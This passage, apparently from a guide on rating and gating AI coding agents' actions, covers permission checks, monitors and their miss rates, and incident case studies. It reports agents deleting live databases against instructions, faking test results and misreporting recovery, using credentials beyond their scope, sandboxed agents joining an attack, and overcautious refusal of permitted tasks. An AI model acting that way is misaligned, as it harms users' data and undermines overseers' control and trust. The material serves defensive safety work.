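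The test covered one malfunction in cars and did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which may do better. Models also seem to be better at judging what an agent has already done. In *AgentBoundary*, an automatic judge's risk scores were within one level of people's in 96.7% of comparisons, but that measure counts one-level differences as agreement, and these can change a tier. For now, a team could use a model as an extra rater and recheck a rating when the model disagrees, but it should not let the model lower a rating by itself.

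### Which remedies are worth using

Written rules are useful only if each entry contains the facts they require. Raters can't apply a severity rule based on the number of records lost if the entry says only "deletes customer data". The team should state the quantity in the entry, then test its rules on a few cases with obvious answers. Such a test might have exposed the odd controllability rule for the slow pod.

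Practising on shared examples probably reduces disagreement. Raters did so in both the payment study and SAFARI, where agreement was around 90%, and participants in the pod workshop asked for example cases. But neither study had a comparison group that skipped the practice, and both gave raters closely specified cases, so the benefit of practice alone is unknown. A team can rate five entries separately and discuss them within an hour or two. The best examples are close to the border between two classes, where people are most likely to disagree.

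Having two people rate every entry independently shows the team where they disagree, though it does not reduce the disagreement. Khastgir and colleagues consider it impractical for carmakers to have two teams do the whole analysis, because it would take too much time and staff. An agent's list is usually shorter, and at five minutes each, a second person could rate 50 entries in about four hours. If that person sees the first set of ratings, the second set may just repeat it.

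The team also needs to decide which differences to discuss. In *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026), three language models rate each tool from 1 to 5, and a person reviews the case if the ratings differ by two or more levels. That threshold is too loose for setting tiers, because a one-level difference can change the tier. It makes more sense to discuss only the entries where the two sets of ratings lead to different tiers.

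Recording the reasons for each rating can turn a disagreement into a question that someone can check. Many disputes between Huang and colleagues' assessors concerned practices that a project documented but had no file to show it enforced. The dispute over the shop's database is similar. If staff have restored the copy 40 times without a failure, they have enough evidence for a 90% success rate but not for 99%, so C1 is too optimistic. They can check the backup settings to see whether the next backup replaces the good copy. But a well-written reason is not itself evidence, as the models' written reasoning in SAFARI shows.

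If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, the team can take the stricter rating. Huang and colleagues did the equivalent by keeping the lower score for a control, but only after both assessors had inspected the same evidence again. This order is important because choosing the stricter rating does not make ratings more accurate. Suppose each rater is right 60% of the time, one step too low 20% of the time and one step too high 20% of the time, and their errors are independent:

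| Method | Too low | Right | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| The higher of two ratings | 4% | 60% | 36% |

The share of correct ratings stays the same, but most of the dangerous errors become errors that waste people's time. This also counteracts the pressure to save money with low ratings. The change is worthwhile for an action that could destroy the customer records, but less so for a harmless action that the agent takes hundreds of times a day, because the extra requests would add to approval fatigue.

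The team should apply this rule to the tier, not to each rating separately. Suppose one person rates an entry S3, E2, C2 and another rates it S2, E3, C2. Both combinations give an A, which is Tier 1. Taking the higher of each rating would give S3, E3, C2, which is a B and therefore Tier 2, although neither person thought the action needed a check. The stricter tier may still be right if each noticed a danger the other missed, and their written reasons should show whether that happened.

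## When the same action is safe in one setting and dangerous in another

Raters can also disagree because they picture different settings. The shop's agent runs its test suite many times a day, and each run begins by resetting the customer records to made-up values. If the database is temporary, a failure wastes a few minutes, so the entry gets S1, E4, C1, which is QM and Tier 0.

If the same command always runs the tests on the live database, each run overwrites real customer records, so severity is S3 while exposure stays at E4. Controllability is C3, worse than the C2 for a single bad command on that database, because the agent would report that the tests had passed, and the next backup could replace the good copy before anyone looked. The ratings add up to 10, which gives ASIL D and Tier 4.

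### What can change the risk

The fact that makes a command dangerous often doesn't appear in its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, and a file in the project determines what `make clean` deletes. In one workspace, it deletes only files that `make` will recreate, but in another it deletes the source code and the project's history.

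The table lists six things that can change an action's rating, with illustrative examples.

| What varies | Harmless case | Dangerous case | Where to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The tests reset a temporary database | They reset the live one | The database address the tests use |
| Parameters | An email goes to one colleague | It goes to every customer | The arguments of the call |
| State of the system | A Git reset finds nothing to discard | It discards a day of uncommitted work | Git's status report |
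| Destination | Code goes to the team's private repository | It goes to a public one | The hosting service's settings |
| Authorisation | The agent deletes the user's own old files | It deletes a colleague's | The user's request, if it says whose files |
| Earlier actions | The agent posts a summary after reading public pages | It does so after reading a private file | The session log |

Ordinary code can look up most of these facts before a call runs. Authorisation is the hardest to look up, because users rarely spell out everything they permit.

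Agents often fail to look for such facts themselves. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 coding tasks. In one group of tasks, the request sounds reasonable, but a note or a setting in the workspace shows that carrying it out would do harm. Resetting a database, for instance, is routine in development but catastrophic in production. Even the best model had a harmful violation rate above 54% across all the tasks. That figure may be too high, because Wu and colleagues later corrected false positives in the scoring. With no check in place, they measured harm in 19.7% of one model's runs and 52.7% of another's on 682 of the tasks.

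### Rating for the worst setting

The simplest approach is to rate the action for the most dangerous setting it could run in. Suppose about once a month, someone leaves the live database's address in the test configuration, and the agent runs the tests once before anyone corrects it. Exposure is then E3, and S3, E3, C3 gives a rating of C, so every test run needs a person's approval. At 50 runs a day, staff would get 18,250 requests a year to catch about 12 dangerous runs. Because of approval fatigue, they would probably approve the dangerous runs too.

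Making the mistake rarer would not remove the requests, because the shop's minimum-tier rule keeps any entry rated S3 and C3 in Tier 3 or above unless the situation cannot arise.

Carmakers have the same problem. In *Introducing ASIL inspired dynamic tactical safety decision framework for automated vehicles*, Khastgir, Sivencrona and colleagues (2017) note that analysts may be tempted to pick the worst case when a hazardous event is defined broadly, which raises the ASIL and the development cost. A more detailed list of events can lower the level for some parts. But ISO's warning about splitting situations too finely still applies. Separating test runs by database is justified because the harm differs, whereas separating them by day of the week would only make each exposure look smaller.

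Rating an action for its worst setting is still reasonable when the agent rarely takes it. If the agent changes the shop's tax settings twice a year, a person can approve both changes without first working out which one is dangerous.

### Writing the condition into the tier

A team can write a conditional tier, such as "Tier 0 if the database is temporary, otherwise Tier 4", and have code check the condition. For example, when an agent runs software tests, the program that starts them could create a new database, give the tests a password that works only there, and confirm that they are connected to it before continuing. If any step fails, the tests don't start. The check takes a programmer some time to write and maintain, but it adds no approval requests.

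The condition should check whether a system is actually in production rather than rely on its name. By default, the automatic check in Claude Code treats any host with "prod" or "production" in its name as sensitive, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. This is a sensible fallback, but it may miss a live database called "shop-main", so Anthropic recommends listing production systems explicitly.

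The agent must also be unable to change the result of the check. If it can edit the settings file that names the database, the check depends on the agent's good behaviour. If the result is unknown, the action should count as dangerous. The code should run the check immediately before the call, since someone could change the settings after an earlier check. To verify that the check works, the team can point the settings at a decoy database and confirm that the tests do not start.

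An older rule based only on the command can bypass all this. In Claude Code, a rule that allows "npm test", a common way to run tests, takes effect before the automatic check, so the check never examines the run. Anthropic offers a setting that suspends such rules and sends nearly all shell commands to the check, but each command then has to wait for a decision. Even with that setting on, the command does not show which database the tests use.

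If the shop can keep the live password off the machine where the tests run, it doesn't need a condition, because the dangerous case can no longer arise and its exposure is E0. Conditions are more useful when the agent needs both settings for its work, as when it pushes code to private and public repositories.

### Judging each call as it happens

People can't write conditions for situations they haven't thought of, so the third answer is to assess each call when the agent makes it, using the facts available at that moment.

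In an early precedent from the car industry, Khastgir and colleagues suggest that an automated car recalculate its Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) while driving, because they consider conventional hazard analysis "frozen in time". Sensors measure speeds and distances, and a set of rules converts the measurements into the three ratings that determine the ASIL: severity, exposure and controllability. If the ASIL is too high, the car changes how it drives.

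In one example, a car with adaptive cruise control travels at 72 km/h, 40 metres behind one car and 20 metres ahead of another. Its radar mistakes water spray for a vehicle and the car brakes hard, so the car behind might hit it. The rules rate this S3 for severity, E4 for exposure and C3 for controllability, which gives ASIL D. If the car speeds up relative to the one behind, the severity rating falls to S2 and the controllability rating to C2, so the sum of the three ratings drops from 10 to 8, which gives ASIL B. Speeding up helps only until the car gets too close to the one in front.

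This was a worked example, not a road test. The system that detects the hazard would have to meet ASIL D, because every later decision depends on it. The severity rules come from the same group's earlier work, in which experts who used such rules still reached different results. A computer would apply the rules consistently, including any mistakes in them.

The most useful idea for agents is that the car can improve its rating by changing its situation. An agent could do the same by backing up a database before altering it. In one test by Wu and colleagues, a command to update a database's structure would also have deleted three tables, and their system, Caper, blocked it. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update.

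Caper runs the command before deciding whether to allow it. It saves a snapshot of the agent's container (an isolated environment for running programs), cuts off the network, and records what the command does. A separate model compares a short report of the effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent gets the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

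Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool damages files, each paired with a harmless version that uses the same command. With Caper, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions. Without the report of effects, Caper's reviewing model blocked 61.8% of them because it could not tell the two versions apart.

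The researchers built those tasks to suit the problem Caper solves. Caper's advantage was smaller but still large on Hu and colleagues' tasks, where harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with the other systems.

The delay and fees were modest. A typical decision took 3.2 seconds, and the sandbox added about half a second for each allowed command. Model fees were $0.019 per task, compared with $0.017 for the same reviewer without a trial run. A more serious limitation is that a rollback restores only the container. A refund or an email cannot be tried out first, and a tool may behave differently the next time it runs. A trial could still work well for the shop's tests, because with the network off they could not reach the live database, and their attempt to connect would appear in the report.

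### What Anthropic's check knows about the setting

Claude Code's automatic check evaluates commands without running them. The version Anthropic described in March 2026 uses only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. When Anthropic added the agent's own messages and the results of its calls, the check became worse at catching overeager actions. Removing the user's messages gave the fewest misses, but the check then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

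With this design, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the check can't determine whether the agent found the number in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because an attacker's instructions would also enter through tool results.

This version of the check blocked 0.4% of ordinary calls, but those calls came from Anthropic's own employees, so a company with unfamiliar systems might see more false alarms. It missed 17% of real overeager actions, mostly by misreading consent. For example, it might take the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the check's instructions, but every fix it found made the check worse overall.

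*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test on deliberately ambiguous requests, which found a much higher miss rate of 81%.

By August 2026, Anthropic had given the check more facts about the setting:

- Before a push or a pull request, it finds out whether the destination is public, private or trusted.
- Before a Git command that could discard uncommitted work, it gets the repository's current status.
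- It has rules that separate secrets from other confidential information and say where each may go.

The additions followed a two-week exercise in which the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved check caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is fairly good evidence that context helps. However, the attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, and Anthropic does not offer 7% as an estimate for normal use.

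### When nobody has said what is allowed

More facts about the setting don't help a permission check that has no information about what the user permits. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, recorded 143 actions by Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised. In 132 of them, the agent broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the results of its tool calls. For example, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files without saying that it could delete only the user's own.

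The researchers then added to each request a sentence naming the permitted environment, owner and part of the project, and reran each product's check on the same actions.

| Result across the three products | Original request | With the scope stated |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions missed | 67% to 92% | 8% to 26% |
| Authorised actions blocked | 10% to 42% | 2% to 3% |

Reducing both kinds of error with one change is unusual, because a stricter check normally blocks more harmless work. Using stronger models for the checks did not reliably help. The agents also behaved better when they knew the scope, and none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 new runs with the added sentence.

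These results probably show the best case. Yang and colleagues took the sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so each one was complete and correct. They did not test partial or mistaken sentences, and a real user may not know in advance which limits matter. The original requests were also ambiguous by design, so the high miss rates do not describe ordinary work.

The study also suggests that information about the target is useful when the scope is stated, since knowing that a file belongs to a colleague matters only if there is a rule about colleagues' files. In a separate comparison of nine models, adding tool results and details such as each file's owner left the miss rate close to 60% when the scope was unstated. When the scope was stated, the miss rate was 9%, and the extra information lowered it to 1%.

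That conflicts with Anthropic's reason for withholding tool results. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier result. Even with the scope stated, the models missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations without the results and 4% with them. But Yang and colleagues did not test results that contained planted instructions. A reasonable compromise is for ordinary code to look up the job's owner and pass only that fact to the check, much as Anthropic now does with Git's status.

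A permission rule also needs to override a judgement that the damage would be small, because a colleague who loses a file may disagree with that judgement. Codex's reviewer rates authorisation and risk separately, and it sometimes approved actions it had rated as poorly authorised because the risk seemed limited.

The shop can state most of its scope once instead of in every request. Anthropic's check accepts a plain-language description of a company's repositories, storage and sensitive systems, and the guide suggests writing it as if for a new engineer. The shop might write that the agent may reset temporary databases, that the live database is called "shop-main", and that customer records must stay on the shop's own systems. Hard limits still belong in the code or the permissions, because the check has to interpret the description.

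### Why an agent should not rate its own actions

The agent already knows the request and has read the files, so letting it choose the tier may seem efficient. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested whether agents act on risks that they can name when asked. They used 328 cases in which an agent had done something risky, and tested nine models in three ways:

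| Test | Share of cases passed |
|---|---|
| Say whether a short description of the action is risky | Over 98% |
| Say whether the full record of the run is risky | 60% to 88% |
| Continue the task safely from just before the risky action | 5% to 26% |

A model might answer that it is risky to delete files without checking whether they are important, then do so when a user asks it to free up disk space.

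The gap is probably smaller than it looks in the table. Every case was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have passed the first two tests. The third test required the highest possible safety score, in situations where agents had already gone wrong. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Newer evidence shows the same pattern, although less starkly. *AURA-Eval* tested 20 models on 1,249 decisions. The leading models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases where there was a safe way to do what the user asked, but in 27% to 40% of cases where there was none and the agent should have stopped or suggested something else. Models that recognised the risk in their written reasoning generally acted more safely, but one small model still acted unsafely in about half the cases where it had spelled out the consequences.

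The study also changed scenarios one feature at a time. When the researchers removed the chance for someone to review an action before it took effect, 45 of 86 previously safe decisions became unsafe. In some of these cases, the agent may have acted as before, and the action became unsafe only because nobody would catch a mistake. Either way, the agents did not become careful enough to make up for the missing review. A good record under Tier 3 is therefore weak evidence that an action is safe in Tier 0, and the team should test the agent without approvals before relaxing the tier.

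Self-rating can also be too strict. *AgentBoundary* uses versions of the same workflow that differ in how risky the task looks and whether the agent has permission. GPT-5.5 avoided 99.5% of the forbidden actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky. If it chose its own tiers, it would probably send a lot of permitted work to a person.

Agents act more safely when a separate reviewer checks their actions, even if the reviewer uses the same model. Tang and colleagues had a second copy of each model summarise the situation in general terms and then criticise the agent's proposed action. This raised the share of cases that Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled safely from 18% to 80%. Giving the agent safety guidelines instead raised it to 55%. An agent can therefore reasonably ask for a stricter tier than the one on the list, but it should not be able to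 give itself a looser one.

### Changes that void a tier

A tier is valid only for the agent and the setting that the team had in mind. Five kinds of change should send the team back to its list:

| Change | Example at the shop | What to rate again |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The shop switches to a newer model | The kinds of failure on the list and the estimated error rate |
| New tool | The agent can now post on social media | Sequences that could end with customer data leaving the shop |
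| New credential | A developer puts the live database's password on the test machine | Every action that could use it, including the tests |
| New data source | The agent starts reading customers' product reviews | Entries about planted instructions and private data |
| New user group | Customers can give the agent instructions, not just staff | What a request can authorise, and how often each situation arises |

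Losing a database is just as severe with a new model, but changing the model or the software around it can change how often the agent loses one. In *AgentBoundary*, DeepSeek V4 Pro by itself avoided 83.6% of the forbidden actions that looked routine. Inside DeepSeek's own agent software, it avoided 94.3% but also completed fewer of the permitted tasks.

Adding a tool can change how a model behaves as well as which actions are available to it. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports cases in which a model refused in its text but made the prohibited tool call anyway. Good answers in chat are therefore poor evidence of how a model will behave with tools.

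For actions in Tiers 2 and 3, the team also has to watch for changes to the automatic check. Anthropic updates the built-in rules between releases, and teams that keep the defaults get the updates automatically. After an update, the shop can rerun a few dangerous commands against a test system to see whether the check still blocks them.

Whoever makes a change should report it but should not re-rate the affected actions alone, because that person usually wants the change to go live. One named owner of the list can re-rate the affected entries before the change takes effect. If the re-rating would loosen an entry's tier, a second person should rate that entry independently. If a change is discovered only after it takes effect, the affected actions should move to at least Tier 3 until the owner has re-rated them.

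Software can catch some unreported changes. Each time someone starts the agent, a program can compare its model version, tools and credentials with those recorded beside the ratings, and block the launch if they differ. This check would catch the live password the developer added, but not a tenfold increase in the shop's orders, so the owner also needs to review the whole list on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months. Most changes need far less work than a full review. If a new credential affects five entries, rating them again at five minutes each takes 25 minutes.

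## Checking the tiers against incident reports

A team can also compare its list with reports of what other people's agents have done. Reports are useful for finding hazards that nobody on the team thought of. In one case that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the command line treats "~" as shorthand for that directory. Reports also help the team check its severity ratings, since they describe how bad a failure turned out to be.

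Incident reports cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because they leave out the calls that ran without trouble. Ten reports of deleted databases could come from 10,000 database commands or from ten million. Aviation has the same problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) notes that NASA warns against using its voluntary safety reports to estimate how often incidents happen.

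### Why harm seems to rise with autonomy

The Agent Incident Registry holds 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Some are accidents, and others are attacks that researchers demonstrated without hurting anyone. In 336 records, a generative AI system took the action itself, and 81 of those (24%) involved real harm. That percentage depends heavily on how many demonstrations the registry includes. Excluding records from the ten websites that supplied the most raises it to 40%.

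The share of records with real harm also rises with the agent's autonomy, from 8% to 54%. This looks like an argument for strict tiers, but splitting the records by type gives a different picture:

| Autonomy | Vulnerability reports and demonstrations | Real-world attacks, and failures with no attacker | All records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 1 of 76 harmful | 6 of 7 harmful | 8% |
| Needs approval | 0 of 23 | 2 of 2 | 8% |
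| Semi-autonomous | 0 of 117 | 40 of 52 | 24% |
| Fully autonomous | 2 of 26 | 30 of 33 | 54% |

Vulnerability reports and demonstrations almost never involve real harm at any level of autonomy, while other records usually do. The overall share of records involving real harm is high for fully autonomous agents mainly because most of their records are of these other types, whereas nearly all the records for assistants are vulnerability reports and demonstrations. When Kumar and colleagues gave every level the whole registry's mix of record types, the shares involving real harm were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%.

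This doesn't show that autonomy is harmless either. The registry has only 25 records of agents that needed approval, and nobody knows how many agents of each kind are in use.

The most useful records for a team setting tiers are the 92 failures with no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. Many safety tests leave such failures out. Kumar and colleagues found an attacker in all 1,054 cases of one well-known test, InjecAgent.

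### Rebuilding incidents to test their causes

An incident report can describe the harm correctly but get the cause wrong. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested reported causes by rebuilding incidents offline in a project called ROGUE-AI, with language-model agents doing most of the work. The project collected 253 incidents and compared each record with the most detailed source it could open. It corrected 76 records, usually changing a number, a date or a model name, and found two more that conflicted with their sources.

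The agents then built two copies of an incident's setting. One contains the hazard named in the report, and the other, called a matched control, is meant to lack only that hazard. In the rebuild of the Replit deletion, for example, the project's tests use the live database in one copy and a temporary database in the control. A model gets the same task in both, and ordinary code checks the files and records afterwards for harm.

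Wang and colleagues made 108 of these replications and ran five models three times on each. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and at most 1% of control runs, which is strong evidence that the hazards caused the harm in the rebuilt settings. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of runs on the 63 replications it completed, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models on the same replications.

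Wang and colleagues also report that 89% of the replications reproduced the harm. This figure measures how many of the reported mistakes are possible, not how often agents make them, because a replication counts if any model causes the harm even once. The five models caused the harm in 57 of the 108 replications. Another 23 reproduced it only with older or weaker models, and 16 only after changes, such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a product detail that the build had left out.

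Differences between the replications explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between the five models explained only 2%. This supports rating an action together with its situation. It also suggests that switching to a similar model will usually reduce harm less than removing the hazard.

The rebuilt settings are only approximations. When another model independently rebuilt 11 of the incidents, the two versions agreed in only six cases on whether the incident repeated. Wang and colleagues also ran ten of the replications in two real products, Codex and Claude Code, and each caused harm in only one, which was the same for both. In that replication, some files on a Mac are empty placeholders for files stored online, and the agent copies the placeholders and deletes the originals, so the contents are lost. Both products did this in all three runs, so a team whose agent tidies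 files should include this hazard in its list.

Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm in the ROGUE-AI collection, 62 (86%) had no attacker. Usually the agent was doing its task and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a production path in a settings file. The share is lower in the registry, where 34 of the 81 harmful records (42%) had no attacker. The two projects use different counting rules. ROGUE-AI, for instance, excludes cases where the agent did what a malicious owner wanted. By either count, a hazard list that covered only attacks would miss a large share of the harmful incidents.

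Some hazards appear only when many agents run at once. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes that were supposed to be isolated. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a board that one agent had set up, and 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues rebuilt only the first step, with 70 agents, half of which lacked a key they needed. When a settings file listed a message board, 11 of those 35 agents posted requests for help, but none did when the same line listed a read-only service. In another run, 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted even though their instructions forbade messaging other agents. A team that runs many copies of an agent should therefore include any service the copies share in its inventory.

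### What prevented harm in the replications

About half of the replications also ran with safeguards taken from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes. None of the five models caused harm when a simulated user had to confirm actions, but that user always approved only what the task had asked for. Approval by real people will work less well, as the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment showed. Confirmation can also interfere with the task. One model finished only 7 of 27 tasks with it, although the other four finished a larger share with it than without any safeguard.

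Rules that match the text of an action stopped most of the harm at first, but some of the harm returned when the researchers changed the action's form. One check scanned outgoing messages for account balances but missed the same balances in an attached file. Zhong and colleagues found the same weakness in 52 of their 290 reports, in which a filter examined the wording of a command rather than its effect on files.

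The easiest safeguard to add was a warning after each tool output that stated the hazard and its consequence, for example that running the tests deletes the production database. Wang and colleagues tried this on the replications where the models failed most often. With a neutral note of the same length, harm occurred in 83% to 98% of runs. With the warning, harm fell to 1 run in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to 62% or less for the other models. Repeating the user's rule helped much less.

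A team could take the wording of such warnings from its own hazard list, since each entry names the failure and the harm. The warnings can't replace a check, because some models take a hazardous action even after reading about the hazard, and because the warnings would cover only the hazards on the list.

### How bad the reported failures were

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) confirmed 547 safety failures among 16,586 problem reports about coding tools and rated 326 of them (60%) high or critical. Those labels do not match the illustrative classes S0 to S3. One critical failure was the loss of 3,421 lines of working code, or 23 days of work, which the shop's table would put at about S2. The paper's scale also combines severity with recoverability, since a "high" failure is one that people can repair with a lot of manual work.

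The individual cases are more useful than the labels. In one, an agent set up a database that cost $375 a month for a small development project. The developer noticed six months later, when the bill had reached $2,400 for something that should have cost about $30. A team looking at one month's cost would rate this S1, but severity is rated as if nobody intervenes, so it should be at least S2.

More than 65% of the failures happened during bug fixing, setup or configuration. These may be the jobs people most often give coding agents, so the figure doesn't show that they are the riskiest.

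Zhong and colleagues' file-damage reports are the better source on controllability. Of the cases with clear outcomes, 40% involved permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. If those shares held for all accidents, lost files would be C3 by default. The reports probably overstate the problem, because someone who restores a file in a minute has little reason to post about it. Still, a team that wants a better rating than C3 needs evidence from its own test restores. The harm also reached beyond the project folder in 42% of cases, so an inventory limited to that folder would be too narrow.

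Few of these reports concern an agent that knowingly defied its user. METR, which evaluates AI models, lists 44 such cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* and scores each for overreach and deception. In 25, the agent did some of both. None of the agents took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. This partly supports reviewing logs under Tier 1, although such a review finds harm only after it has happened.

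Each collection has its own bias:

| Collection | How cases got in | What it probably over-represents |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Searches of 17 kinds of source, mainly in English | Companies and researchers that publish a lot |
| Wang and colleagues | Web searches for incidents reported since January 2025, with the best-documented ones first in line for rebuilding | Incidents that people write about in detail |
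| Al Hasan and Biswas | Public problem reports for 13 coding models and tools, which models filtered and people then checked | Failures that users noticed and bothered to report |
| Zhong and colleagues | 205 GitHub reports, plus 85 from social media, forums, blogs and a vulnerability database | Serious or surprising file damage |
| METR | 18 cases from its own tests, 24 from public documents and 2 from companies that stayed anonymous | Cases that looked interesting or that companies chose to share |

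Several of the collections draw on the same GitHub pages and news stories, so a failure that appears in three of them may have happened only once. METR also says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

### Rating three deletions as a team could have beforehand

Well-documented cases let us test the ratings and the tiers together. Hindsight makes dangers look obvious, so the corrected ratings below use only facts that a team could have looked up at the time. Like the scales, these ratings are illustrative.

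| Incident | Plausible rating beforehand | Tier | Rating after checking the facts | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | S3 E0 C3 | 0 | S3 E4 C3 | 4 |
| PocketOS | S3 E1 C1 | 0 | S3 E1 C3 | 3 |
| DataTalks.Club | S3 E2 C1 | 0 | S3 E2 C3 | 3 |

PocketOS and DataTalks.Club reach Tier 3 only because of the floor for entries with both S3 and C3.

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the company SaaStr during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The AI Incident Database's *LLM-integrated code assistants* reports that the user had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes. The agent also faked test results and delayed the recovery by wrongly claiming that nobody could roll the database back.

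Exposure is the rating a team would most likely have got wrong. Development and the live site shared one database, so the situation arose every day. A team that assumed development had its own database would have chosen E0, because the agent could not then have reached live data. Looking up the database's address would have shown that it was shared. Controllability is C3 because the user had no tested way to restore the data.

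Wang and colleagues' replication is evidence that the shared database was the cause. The models wiped the live records in about half of the runs with a shared database and in none of the 15 control runs. However, the result varied by model, and one of the five did not wipe the records in any of its 60 repeat runs.

Tier 4 would have prevented the loss because the agent would have had no access to the live database. Tier 3 would probably have been enough too, since the command would have waited for approval from the user, who had already forbidden changes. The only safeguard in place was the user's written instruction, which the agent did not follow.

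A similar accident happened a year later. According to the AI Incident Database, the engineer Bruno Lemos reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had emptied a table of users in a live database after he asked it for made-up data for local testing. The test database's address pointed to the live database, the same hazard as in the shop's test suite.

The fullest account of the April 2026 PocketOS deletion is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. Crane explains that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment when a credential did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token from an unrelated file. The company had created the token only for managing web domains.

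A team might have left the deletion off its list because the agent had no tool for deleting volumes. Listing every credential the agent could reach would have added it. A team that did rate the deletion could have chosen C1 because deletions in Railway's dashboard have a 48-hour hold. But Railway's API documentation described deletion through the API as permanent. Another customer had lost a volume that way 11 days earlier, and an employee confirmed in Railway's *Postgress volume lost* that the hold did not apply.

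Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, disputes this and lists narrower types of token, but admits that the setup process did not make the choice obvious. A team could have checked whether the token was limited to domains by trying it on something else in a test project.

Whether Tier 3 would have prevented the loss depends on how the team would have enforced it. The agent sent a web request from the command line, so a rule for Railway's own delete command would have missed it. If every network command had needed approval, the user, who hadn't asked for a deletion, would have had good reason to refuse. Keeping the token off the machine would have been more reliable, because it wouldn't have depended on anyone reading the request carefully.

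In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev describes an incident at **DataTalks.Club**, the learning community he built. He was moving a second website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, when an AI agent ran a Terraform command that wiped the infrastructure behind the community's course platform. Terraform creates and removes cloud infrastructure from a written description.

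The details of this incident change its lesson, because short versions can give the impression that the agent acted alone. Fortune (2026) reports that Grigorev noticed the destruction only after it had begun, and traces it to a setup mistake on a new laptop. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev explains that the two projects shared a network to save money. Tom's Hardware adds that Claude had advised against sharing. According to BestHub's retelling of the post-mortem, Grigorev asked the agent to delete some duplicate resources, the agent suggested the Terraform command, and Grigorev approved it.

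The controllability rating would again have been wrong. An analyst might have chosen C1 because the database had daily snapshots, but these appeared to be gone too after the deletion. Deleting a spare database as a test would have shown whether its snapshots survived.

Tier 3 might well have failed, because a person approved the command. Inexperience was not the problem, since Grigorev teaches Terraform. The automatic check might also have failed, because when Anthropic's check misses a dangerous action, it has usually classified the action as one the user agreed to. Tier 4 would have worked if the agent's credentials had not allowed it to delete the live database.

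This case suggests changing Tier 3 so that the approver of a bulk deletion sees a list of everything the command will remove. Terraform can print this list in advance. Without it, an approver could think a request to delete "duplicates" is safe when the command would also delete the live database.

As in the PocketOS case, the hosting provider had a copy of the data that the customer did not know about. AWS found the snapshot and restored it within 24 hours, including a table of 1,943,200 course answers. A team that rated severity from these two outcomes would choose a rating milder than S3, even though the customers were lucky that the copies existed.

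### When the agent was not to blame

One of the two records in the ROGUE-AI collection that conflicted with their sources concerned a Swedish television show. According to a headline, an AI agent had deleted the finished season, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. A team that relied on the headline might have moved all video deletions to Tier 4 and left its employees' permissions unchanged.

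Smaller errors are more common. Mallett (2026) states in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that Anthropic operates Cursor, the coding tool PocketOS was using, but Anthropic supplied the model and another company made Cursor. The difference matters to a team deciding whether a new model or a new tool would reduce its risk. Early reports can also mislead. Crane published the PocketOS account while the data still seemed lost and the newest usable backup was three months old, so anyone who read only that post would record a permanent loss.

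Before changing a rating, a team should look for an account from the company, the vendor or the person affected, and check whether a later account corrects it. A team can still find a useful question in a mistaken story. For example, a production company could check whether it can restore its own footage, regardless of who deleted the Swedish show.

### What a report needs for re-rating

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists three kinds of information investigators need to find an incident's cause: activity logs, details of the system and details of its tools. The table applies this list to re-rating and adds the size of the loss before recovery and how well the backups performed.

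| What the team wants to check | What the report should contain |
|---|---|
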